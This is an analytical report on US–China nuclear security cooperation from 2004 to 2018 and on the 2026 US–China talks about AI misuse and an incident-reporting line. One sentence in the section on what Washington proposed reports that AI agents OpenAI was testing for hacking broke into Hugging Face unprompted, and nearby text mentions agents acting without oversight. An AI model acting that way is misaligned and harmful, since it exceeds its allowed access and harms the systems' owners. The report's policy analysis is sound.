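A better explanation is that the main projects were finished. By the end of 2018, the Olympic sites had their alarms, Chinese customs was running the Yangshan detectors, the training center was open, and engineers had converted three reactors. Einhorn adds that cooperation with China had never been as extensive as cooperation with Russia, so there was less to continue. But four Chinese-built reactors still used HEU, and the April 2018 agreement shows that officials on both sides knew there was more to do.

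Rivalry best explains why no new projects followed. NTI says that strategic competition "derailed official engagement," and the American hesitation that Pomper and Gogna described supports this explanation. But earlier periods of bad relations had not stopped the work. Rivalry probably did more harm after 2018 because so little was under way. Cancelling the Nigerian operation would have meant abandoning a trained team and a finished reactor core, while an annual meeting could lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

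The pandemic then lengthened the gap. It interrupted Hecker's workshops with Chinese weapons scientists and kept foreign trainees away from the Beijing center. But experts from the two countries held a nuclear security meeting in 2022, when they still could not meet in person, so officials presumably could have too.

### What China still runs

Much of what the two countries built or bought together still exists, because China owned it and paid to run it. Public evidence of its present use varies:

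| What remains | Who runs it | Latest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Center of Excellence | State Nuclear Security Technology Center | Still training people from across the Asia-Pacific in 2026 |
| Radiation detectors at Yangshan and other ports | Chinese customs | Nearly 2,500 portal monitors nationwide at the end of 2018 |
| Customs training center at Qinhuangdao | Chinese customs | Staff described its courses in 2020 |
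| Converted prototype reactor in Beijing | CIAE | Reached full power on LEU in March 2016 |
| Security upgrades at eight Olympic sites | The sites' operators | Finished in May 2008, with little public information since |

There is clear evidence of current use only for the Beijing center. Alarms and detectors need maintenance, and without official contacts the United States has no regular way to learn whether they still work.

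### The expert dialogue

Since 2018, NTI has held unofficial talks with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and SNSTC, the state body that runs the Beijing center. Diplomats call such talks Track II dialogue because the participants do not represent their governments. But both Chinese organizations are close to their government, and both sent people to the official dialogue in 2017 and 2018.

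In January 2024 the group met in person for the first time since the pandemic, at SNSTC. NTI reports that the experts discussed cyberattacks on nuclear plants, the security of new reactor designs and China's draft atomic energy law. They also prepared for the IAEA's nuclear security conference that May, which they hoped would allow serious discussion. Governments at the conference then failed to agree on a ministerial declaration, which suggests that experts can do little when officials disagree.

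The most recent meeting took place at the Beijing center on July 28–29, 2026. A large part of it concerned artificial intelligence inside nuclear facilities. Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, describes several uses that the experts considered:

- Security staff could use AI models to create more realistic attack scenarios for testing a site's defenses.
- AI could help accountants keep track of nuclear material, especially while it is in transit.
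- It could also help plants manage other data.

NTI's summary of the meeting also lists detecting intruders as a use. The experts saw dangers too. Attackers could use AI to break into a plant's computers, an AI system could make a mistake, and staff might rely on a system so heavily that they stopped using their own judgment. For example, if software learned to dismiss most alarms at a fuel store as harmless, a guard might stop checking them, leaving no backup if a thief fooled the software.

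According to Thorpe, the participants agreed that humans must remain involved at every stage of a nuclear facility's use of AI, including in decisions. They wanted the IAEA to have the money and authority to govern the use of AI in nuclear security, and they thought countries with new nuclear programs should make training in AI safety a priority. These principles are broad, and a plant manager would still need to know which decisions a person must make and how quickly, because a guard with two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation has little control over the decision.

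The experts concluded that the extra protection small modular reactors need would cancel many of the savings from building them in modules. Both delegations also insisted that no country should attack nuclear facilities in wartime.

The meeting showed that specialists from the two countries can still agree on difficult technical subjects, but the participants could not commit money, open a site or bind a regulator. Both known in-person meetings since the pandemic have been in China, which may partly reflect Chinese travel rules. Hecker recalls that China severely restricted foreign travel for the participants in his workshops after 2013, so unofficial contact also depends on what the governments allow.

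### "Containment Breach" and the position in 2026

Political opposition in Washington has grown since the official dialogue lapsed. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, working with other committees, published *Containment Breach*, the report on joint research papers that reminded Hecker of the Cox Report. The committees accused the Energy Department of failing to secure its research and so letting the Chinese government use taxpayer-funded work to strengthen its military and technology.

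Hecker objects that the report does not account for how far China has already risen. He accepts that the United States should protect the technologies in which it still leads, but he thinks it should concentrate on staying ahead through its own research, because China has the scientists and money to advance without American help. He wants the country to avoid both paranoia in the government and naivety in some American institutions.

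His argument is strongest against cutting off contact in general. It does not fully answer the committees, because funding research that helps a rival's military could be a mistake even if the rival is already strong. The committees' count of joint papers is also inconclusive, because it does not show how many had any military value. The committees were mainly concerned with scientific research, and teaching guards to respond to an alarm carries much less risk. But an Energy Department official who proposed such training would now have to explain that difference to Congress.

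*Containment Breach* makes it harder to revive the official dialogue, but it did not cause the lapse, since it appeared about seven years after the last known session.

In July 2026 Hecker wrote that military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters was "essentially nonexistent" and that even unofficial dialogue was limited. He has long argued for more cooperation, which might lead him to describe its absence starkly, but Thorpe also writes that official channels are down and doubts that the two governments could build something like the Beijing center today.

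## Why the cooperation lasted and what ended it

American and Chinese officials kept working together on nuclear security from 2004 to 2018, despite arms sales to Taiwan, hacking charges and the start of a trade war. They began no major new projects after 2018. Plausible explanations for why the cooperation lasted include a shared fear of terrorism, the use of civilian agencies and the low cost. But a good account should also explain why the laboratory exchanges collapsed in 1999 and why cooperation lapsed after 2018.

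### The five cases

| Case | Who proposed it | Who paid | Who operated it | Sensitivity of the information | Chinese military role | Crises it outlasted | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory exchanges, 1994–1999 | Scientists on both sides | Each side paid its own costs | Weapons laboratories, later also CIAE | High | Yes, through CAEP | Taiwan Strait crisis, 1995–1996 | Ended in 1999 |
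| Ports, 2002–2014 | United States | Mainly the United States | Chinese customs | Medium (trade data) | None | Taiwan arms sales of 2008, 2010 and 2011 | Detectors in Chinese hands, American role mostly lapsed |
| Olympics, 2006–2008 | Both sides | No public breakdown | Owners of the sites | Medium (layouts of civilian sites) | No formal role | Chinese anti-satellite test, January 2007 | Work finished, present condition unknown |
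| Reactors, 2009–2018 | Both sides | United States, China, Britain and Norway | CIAE and institutes in Ghana and Nigeria | Low to medium (civilian core designs) | None | Taiwan arms sales, 2014 hacking charges, 2016 South China Sea ruling, 2018 tariffs | Three converted, four waiting |
| Training center, from 2010 | American officials and President Hu | China 65%, United States 35% | State Nuclear Security Technology Center | Low (mock sites) | No formal role | 2011 Taiwan arms sale, 2014 hacking charges, 2016 South China Sea ruling | Open, with American contact mainly unofficial |

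### Projects and relationships in a crisis

A joint project survives a crisis if the people already working on it can finish it, but the relationship between the two governments survives only if they then start something new. New projects need officials who are willing to defend them, while a nearly finished one can continue because most of the work is already done.

| Crisis | Work that continued | New official work afterward |
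|---|---|---|
| Chinese missile tests near Taiwan, July 1995–March 1996 | Laboratory workshops | Joint demonstration in Beijing, 1998 |
| US arms sale to Taiwan, January 2010 | Talks on reactor conversion | Reactor agreement, September 2010, and training center memorandum, January 2011 |
| US hacking indictments, May 2014 | Construction of the training center | Annual nuclear security dialogue, announced in 2015 |
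| South China Sea ruling, July 2016 | Removal of Ghana's HEU | Dialogue on nuclear smuggling, October 2016 |
| Tariffs and nuclear export limits, 2018 | Removal of Nigeria's HEU | No major project known |

The strongest example of the cooperation surviving a political dispute is from 2010. On January 29 the Obama administration announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $6.4 billion. China suspended military exchanges and postponed talks on arms control and nonproliferation. Yet that April President Hu came to Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit, where he proposed the training center.

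On May 19, 2014, US prosecutors announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies and a labor union. One of the companies, Westinghouse, was building nuclear reactors in China at the time. China suspended a joint working group on cybersecurity, but construction of the Beijing center continued.

In July 2016, an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. Pacific Forum reported fears that the area could become a military flashpoint, and the two countries were also quarreling over an American missile defense system in South Korea. Specialists still began removing the fuel from Ghana's reactor about five weeks after the ruling. In 2017, 1619 Education reported that collaboration between American and Chinese nuclear scientists was intensifying.

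The relationship broke down in 2018, though the projects survived. In August 2022, China retaliated for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan by cancelling or suspending contacts in eight areas, including climate and drug control, but not nuclear security. China may have spared nuclear security deliberately, but by then there was little cooperation left to suspend.

The damage from a crisis seems to have depended more on whether it implicated the cooperation itself than on its size. The laboratory exchanges held their first workshop in January 1996, during a confrontation in which the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan. They collapsed three years later over an accusation of nuclear spying that concerned the laboratories themselves. The exchanges might not have lasted the year in any case, because China broke off official talks on arms control and nonproliferation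 after NATO aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade on May 7, 1999. The 2014 charges also involved nuclear technology, but nobody blamed the nuclear security work for the theft.

### Fear of terrorism and leaders' deadlines

A shared fear of terrorism explains the Olympic work best, because both governments worried about an attack on the Games. For the ports, it mainly explains American participation, and it cannot explain why the laboratory exchanges began seven years before the September 11 attacks. It also does not explain why the cooperation ended. Terrorism became a more pressing concern for China after the attacks in Beijing and Kunming in 2013 and 2014, but the official dialogue lapsed a few years later.

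A more modest version of the argument holds up better. Li Bin, a Chinese arms control expert cited in China Brief, observed that most security issues are zero-sum but that making nuclear material more secure benefits everybody. Even officials who doubted that terrorists could build a bomb could agree with that. The work therefore needed only a shared view that it did no harm. Such a view is easier to reach than a shared fear, but it gives officials less reason to defend the work when it becomes controversial.

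Some projects moved quickly because they had deadlines. The Olympic upgrades had to be ready for the Games, and the last summit sped up the training center and the conversion of the Beijing reactor. The port detectors at Yangshan had no such deadline and took six years. But a deadline was not essential, since the team in Nigeria finished its work more than two years after the last summit.

The end of the summits in 2016 probably contributed to the lapse. The two presidents no longer had a meeting where they needed to announce something, and their officials had less reason to settle disputes over the next project. The annual dialogue was meant to keep the work going, but it met only twice after 2016.

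### Civilian partners and Chinese ownership

The table best supports the explanation that the cooperation lasted because it stayed with civilian bodies. Only one case collapsed, and it was also the only one in which China's military had a formal role.

But this restriction applied only to the Chinese side. Staff from Los Alamos and Sandia, both US weapons laboratories, co-wrote the joint US–Chinese paper describing the Olympic project (Zhou, Yang and colleagues). According to Hecker, the project grew partly out of Los Alamos's contacts with Du Xiangwan, a senior CAEP scientist.

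Chinese weapons experts could also meet Americans in unofficial settings. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarizes Stanford workshops from 2014 to 2020 where analysts from CAEP's Beijing institute discussed nuclear terrorism, the tracing of nuclear material to its source, and North Korea's weapons program. The formal link between the two countries' weapons laboratories was therefore more of an obstacle than the participation of weapons experts.

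Careful rules did not make that link politically safe. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defense of the exchanges, denies that American and Chinese weapons scientists met without supervision and states that elaborate controls were in place from the beginning. Other accounts of the program support this. But controls could not satisfy critics who objected to the Chinese partner itself, regardless of what the scientists discussed, and CAEA and CIAE were easier to defend as partners.

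The work's civilian status helps explain why it survived until 2018, but not why it lapsed afterwards, because the remaining reactors, the radioactive sources and the courses at the Beijing center were all civilian too.

Chinese ownership explains why the training center and the port detectors outlasted American involvement, but not why the cooperation itself lasted. It may even have made the cooperation easier to end, because neither government had to close anything when American specialists stopped coming. Nor did it keep the laboratory exchanges going, although the 1998 demonstration took place in a Chinese building with Chinese nuclear material.

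### Expertise, trade and cost

Unequal expertise gave both sides a reason to start cooperating. American specialists knew more about protecting and measuring nuclear material, and China wanted to learn. Hecker believes that the Chinese weapons scientists were "much more after the 'how' rather than the 'what'". He means that they wanted to learn how American laboratories trained people and did research, because specific weapons information soon goes out of date.

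An article on the website of AFSA, the American diplomats' association, reports that early visitors to China's test site also gathered information on the geology and depth of its tunnels. That information later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. These visits came before the formal program, but they are evidence against the belief in the Bush administration that the United States could not have gained from contact with Chinese weapons scientists.

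That belief shows how unequal expertise could also do harm. When one side knows much more, critics can easily describe an exchange as a gift to the other. Reactor conversion was less open to this objection because China had designed the reactors and the Americans needed its help.

The gap has since narrowed. According to Hecker, China is now building about as much nuclear reactor capacity as the rest of the world combined. Yet in 2022 Chinese officials wanted to resume the dialogue, and the Americans hesitated. If the cooperation had ended because China no longer needed American help, Chinese officials should have lost interest first.

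Commercial interest is most convincing as an explanation for China's cooperation at its ports. China Brief argued that if a nuclear weapon reached another country from a Chinese port, other governments would probably ban Chinese goods. But the same concern for trade made China treat Yangshan's scanning data as proprietary, so it did not share the data that would have shown whether the program worked.

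The security scholar Nancy Gallagher drew a similar conclusion about the wider relationship in *Rethinking U.S.-China Security Cooperation* (2014), arguing that attempts to base security cooperation on economic interdependence or voluntary measures had proved insufficient. She was writing mainly about arms control, where governments have more to lose, so her argument applies less directly to detectors and alarms. Still, the nuclear trade later became a source of distrust. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), China General Nuclear was developing floating nuclear power plants that Washington thought might help the Chinese military in the East and South China Seas.

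Low cost is the weakest explanation for why some projects lasted, because every project in the table was cheap by government standards, including the one that collapsed. A small budget may have kept some projects out of fights over spending, but it did not protect the exchanges from a political scandal or the annual dialogue from neglect.

### The larger program with Russia

American work with Russia is a useful check on these explanations because it was expensive and included military sites. Threat reduction programs with Russia and other former Soviet states began in 1992, according to Hecker's (2008) testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The Soviet collapse had left thousands of warheads and hundreds of tons of weapons-usable material with institutions that could barely pay their guards. Over the next two decades, the United States paid for fences, alarms and inventory systems at dozens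 of Russian sites, including stores of naval and missile warheads. Under a separate commercial deal, it bought reactor fuel that Russia had made by diluting 500 metric tons of HEU, compared with about 2 kg in the two cores that China took back from Africa.

Even near the end, the Energy Department requested $92.3 million in a single year for its projects in Russia, almost five times what the NNSA had spent at Yangshan by the end of 2011.

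The Russian program outlasted NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 and Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. Cooperation at military sites can therefore survive serious crises, and it doesn't have to be cheap to last. Excluding CAEP probably helped the work with China because of the particular suspicion that followed the Cox Report.

American scientists also had a different relationship with the Russians than with the Chinese. Hecker writes that Americans and Russians worked together "as peers." The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out 45 or 46. Hecker thought China would clearly have more to learn, so he wanted any renewed exchange with China to bring the United States security benefits in the short term.

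The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies this contrast in *Keep your enemies safer*. The United States chose to share complex nuclear safety and security technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007, but withheld it from China between 1990 and 1999. He argues that when a government gives such help depends on the process of sharing and the features of the technology, as well as on motives. A country can benefit from a fence or a portal monitor without its weapons designers ever meeting the supplier's, but help with warhead safety requires much closer contact.

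In the early 1980s, Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's test site, where his hosts asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from detonating a weapon without authorization. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was shortsighted. The locks would have made a stolen Chinese weapon harder to use, but to help, US officials would have had to discuss how a rival's warheads worked.

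Cooperation with Russia had survived earlier crises, but most of it ended after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The Energy Department restricted contacts with Russian institutes, and Congress cut off most of the funding. That December, Russian officials told American officials that they would end most of the joint work at Russian sites. By then Russia could afford its own nuclear security, disliked being treated as a recipient of aid, and already had many of the planned upgrades in place.

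Some US–Russian projects outside Russia continued. Soviet-supplied HEU left Poland for Russia in 2016, and Russian contractors worked with the Americans and Chinese on the reactors in Ghana and Nigeria. As with US–China cooperation after 2018, specialists finished work already under way even though the wider relationship had failed.

No crisis between the United States and China from 2004 to 2018 was as severe as the annexation of Crimea. Their cooperation survived arms sales and court rulings, but it might not have survived even a blockade of Taiwan, let alone a war.

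### What ended the cooperation

The cooperation had few unfinished projects left, which made it vulnerable to a change in American policy. In the speech *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, Ford (2019), then a US assistant secretary of state, used civil nuclear cooperation as a case study of Washington's policy shift toward competition. He traced the shift to the National Security Strategy of 2017 and the National Defense Strategy of 2018. The Foreign Service Journal likewise describes how worries about military use of American technology began to outweigh the perceived benefits of nuclear cooperation.

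The work continued for a time under the new strategy. Officials held the third annual dialogue in April 2018, four months after the White House published the National Security Strategy, and the Nigerian operation came later still. But competition made it riskier for an official to propose something new. Even proposing a meeting that costs the government almost nothing may seriously harm an official's career. Simon Thorpe of NTI writes that when relations deteriorate, talks can become "politically costly or infeasible" even if their subject has nothing to do with the dispute.

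In 2010, an American official who supported the work could cite the president's own summit and a pledge by China's leader. By 2019, supporters had no summit or large unfinished project to cite.

Gallagher notes that Americans often expect scientists from different countries to agree more easily if politicians leave them alone, while experts in most other countries regard arms control as inherently political. US–China nuclear security cooperation gives some support to both views. Engineers finished the conversions with little help from the wider US–China relationship, but they could not decide whether there would be another conversion.

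### Limits of the comparison

Five cases are too few to separate the explanations, particularly since the cases overlap. The NNSA took part in the four later projects, and CAEA or CIAE in three of them, so a good working relationship in one project could have helped the others. None of the later projects gave China's military a formal role, all were fairly cheap, and all left their equipment with local operators. If only one of these shared features mattered, the table cannot show which. The Russian program shows that an expensive program at military sites could also last, but Russia differed from China in many ways.

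The two governments also chose projects that they expected to finish. They turned down or never attempted harder ones, such as the joint study of seismic signals and security work at Chinese military sites. They did begin one more ambitious project under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, when they set up a working group to redesign Iran's Arak reactor so that it would produce very little plutonium. Miles Pomper and Sanjana Gogna, in Santoro's collection, report that the project stalled, first during long negotiations between Iran and China and then because the United States left the deal in 2018. Quarrels between Washington and Beijing were not the main cause, but the failure shows that joint reactor work did not always go as smoothly as it did in Ghana.

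Much of the evidence comes from participants. Hecker promoted the laboratory exchanges, and the fullest accounts of the Olympic project and the training center come from people who worked on them. Participants know details that outsiders do not, but they have reasons to emphasize success. The port program is the only project that an independent government auditor, GAO, examined closely, and GAO's report is by far the most critical account of any of the projects. The others may look better partly because nobody audited them.

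## The US–China talks on AI misuse in 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on artificial intelligence in September 2026, after a gap of more than two years. American officials had first described the talks as a way to keep powerful AI models from terrorists and criminals, much as the two countries had once tried to keep uranium from them. By early December the governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a line for reporting AI incidents. They no longer mentioned terrorists or criminals in their public statements, and they had not explained how the line would work.

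### Geneva and Busan

The first official talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them near San Francisco. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, whereas in the nuclear security work neither government had accused the other of stealing nuclear material. The Chinese delegation objected to American technology restrictions and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. No second round took place before Biden left office, although he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

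President Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, mainly to settle trade disputes. China's account of the meeting listed AI among several subjects on which the two countries could cooperate, but almost eleven months passed before officials held talks on it. An unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts ended the same day. In a text published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR 2026), the participants agreed that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone."

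### The May summit and non-state actors

During Trump's summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). No American statement that year came closer to the reasoning behind the nuclear work. Bessent also said that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead in AI, and that China was willing to discuss guardrails because of the American lead.

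The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of May 17 opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him on promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the international community's benefit. He did not mention terrorists, criminals or a protocol.

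The omission does not mean that China rejected the American concern, since its Global AI Governance Initiative had called on countries in October 2023 to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups. But China addressed that call to all countries and wanted the United Nations involved, while Bessent was describing a bargain between the two leading AI powers. China had made a similar distinction on weapons shipments when it accepted inspections ordered by the Security Council but stayed out of the American-led Proliferation Security Initiative.

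Specialists were unsure how much the summit had achieved. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Former American officials were more positive. They thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Hecker had made the same argument for visiting Chinese nuclear laboratories.

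Diplomats and technology officials had handled the Geneva round, but the countries' trade teams were now coordinating on AI, according to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis described this as practical because those teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel. It also said the talks were likely to lean toward trade matters such as export controls. Agencies with their own engineers, such as the NNSA and CAEA, had run most of the nuclear projects and could keep working when trade talks went badly. The AI talks may stop if the trade teams stop meeting.

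### What Washington proposed

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any criminal or terrorist directing them.

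Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw AI's dangers, and that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among its concerns. Nuclear security had no equivalent to agents acting on their own, because uranium doesn't leave storage unless someone takes it.

By early September the American agenda had become more specific. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), a Reuters report, said Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) attributed a similar account to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, the Americans had also suggested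 asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

Self-policing has clear advantages. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see how customers use it, so it may notice an attack before any government does. Neither government would have to let the other inspect its models, and the companies could begin without a treaty.

Self-policing worked poorly at some Chinese nuclear plants, where operators chose which threats to guard against and sometimes hid faults. An AI company could likewise decide that an embarrassing case was too minor to report. Sharing cases would be even harder between competitors, some of whom accuse others of stealing their work. No company can monitor copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

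Monitoring cyberattacks together raises a different problem because both governments run their own hacking operations. American and Chinese customs officers could look for smuggled plutonium without worrying that the smugglers worked for their own government. If the two governments compared records of AI-directed attacks, they might expose their own operations, so each might withhold the most useful evidence.

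### The September talks in New York and Washington

The talks planned for mid-September took place on September 20, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

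The Chinese account was less specific. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report published by China Daily, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of economic and trade consultations.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Each government published its own short account of what the presidents had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts together, and they match closely:

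| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

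The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government continued to write "AI." The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing, but elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a future system far more capable than people. Officials who later decide which incidents to report will need a clearer definition.

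Both texts mention a "next" exchange, so the governments presumably counted the New York meeting as the first. Neither passage refers to non-state actors, cyberattacks or AI companies. Of the American ideas reported since May, the presidents had publicly adopted only the incident line:

| Proposal | First public report | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol against misuse by non-state actors | Bessent, May 14 | No known text, though officials planned to compare ways of testing models |
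| Cooperation in monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks | Press reports, early September | Not in either government's summit passage on AI |
| Laboratories policing themselves and sharing information | Press reports, early September | Not in either government's summit passage on AI |
| Incident line | New York talks, September 20 | Agreed in principle, with no published procedure |

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An incident line suited that position because it did not restrict what any company could build.

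### How an incident line might work

Suppose that an American company discovers a criminal group using its model to attack hospitals in China. A warning would have to pass through several hands:

1. The company tells the US government what it has found.
2. An American official decides whether the case is serious enough to report.
3. The official sends a warning to a Chinese counterpart, with enough detail to be useful.
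4. Chinese officials alert the hospitals and perhaps ask the Americans for more evidence.

The September texts do not settle any of these steps. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

The threshold for reporting can be too low or too high. If officials report every suspicious use of a model, they could create the problem customs officers had at the ports, where harmless cargo set off nearly all the alarms. If they report only disasters, the warning will probably come too late to help.

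A warning can also contain information that the recipient could misuse. To protect the hospitals, Chinese officials would need to know which software flaw the attackers were using, but Chinese intelligence could then use the same flaw elsewhere. A report of a stolen cobalt-60 source gives the recipient much less to use against the sender.

EconoTimes reported that Bessent thinks each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A government that did so would sometimes be admitting to a rival that one of its leading companies had lost control of a product. The IAEA made such admissions easier for nuclear incidents by keeping each country's reports confidential. The two governments have not said whether they will keep AI reports confidential too.

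Even a well-designed line is useless if nobody answers the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so they seem to have had this wider problem in mind.

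### From October to early December

In October, officials discussed making AI cooperation one of the announced results of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Describing the American plans in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. This exchange was narrower than the protocol he had announced in May but easier to begin, because specialists can explain how they test a model without handing it over.

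Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with energy and farm products. He also opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

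The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which the Chinese account had not mentioned. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major military operations. The first description is much broader, because an army makes thousands of small decisions for every major operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It concerns the two countries' own forces, so it is closer to arms control than to keeping AI from terrorists.

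BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. The article is weak evidence that the presidents agreed to any "minimum guardrails," because neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks afterward mention them.

It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the dialogue separately or counted the Shenzhen discussions as that round. Neither government is known to have broken off the talks, although Washington tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw those controls and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the improved relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

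### The AI talks and the 2005 port memorandum

The port project is a useful comparison because it too began with short official statements.

| | AI talks, early December 2026 | Port detection, November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | Short matching passages, published separately | A signed statement of intent and a signed memorandum |
| Named agencies | Bessent and He led the talks, but no agency is publicly responsible for the incident line | U.S. Department of Energy, Chinese customs and the quality inspection agency |
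| Budget | None announced | No public figure for China, but the NNSA had run the Megaports Initiative since 2003 |
| Schedule | A second exchange due in November, with no clear public record of a separate meeting | Technical talks on 11 annexes began three months later |
| Working-level projects | None announced | American customs officers already working with Chinese customs in Shanghai |

The port project was further along in every respect, yet it took another six years to begin screening containers. The AI talks have had much more attention from the presidents, who have met three times in seven months. That could speed up decisions, as the nuclear summits did for the Beijing training center. But in 2005 the customs services and the NNSA already had staff who knew what to do once the leaders had signed.

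The January 2004 statement of intent on nuclear security is a closer match for the AI texts and is just as brief. But it named two agencies and specific subjects, while the AI texts name no agencies and describe their subject only as risks and benefits.

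## Technical parallels between nuclear material and AI capabilities

The American and Chinese statements of 2026 left open what specialists from the two countries would do together. The nuclear work suggests four tasks, each with a rough counterpart in AI:

| Nuclear method | What it did | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Port detectors | Checked ordinary cargo for radioactive material | Screening users and requests at the companies that run models |
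| Reactor conversion | Removed weapons-usable fuel and kept the reactor useful | Models that keep their useful skills but lack dangerous knowledge |
| Beijing training center | Let both countries practice on mock sites | Joint work on testing methods |
| IAEA incident database | Collected reports of lost, stolen and smuggled material | Shared reports on malicious users |

Companies and government agencies already do some version of each, though mostly without a partner in the other country.

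### Chan's proposals and Zheng's objection

The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Several participants published essays on whether their governments could work together against misuse by non-state actors. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, makes three proposals:

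- The two countries would agree on common guidelines for releasing models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. This would prevent "safety arbitrage," in which a malicious user looks for the least restrictive model in either country.
- They would share information about people who try to misuse models, such as what those people asked for, how they behaved and who they might be.
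- They would set up emergency channels. If a group attacked one country and made the attack seem to come from the other, officials could establish the facts before the crisis grew.

Zheng Lefeng, replying to Chan, doubts that an agreement between two countries would be enough. In Zheng's account, nuclear nonproliferation rested on three pillars. Strict controls made the critical materials and technologies hard to get. Export controls, security conventions and national obligations made governments responsible for the companies and people under their authority. The major powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng argues that this system can't be applied directly to AI because AI is cheap to use, has both civilian and military uses, and has already spread through ordinary commerce.

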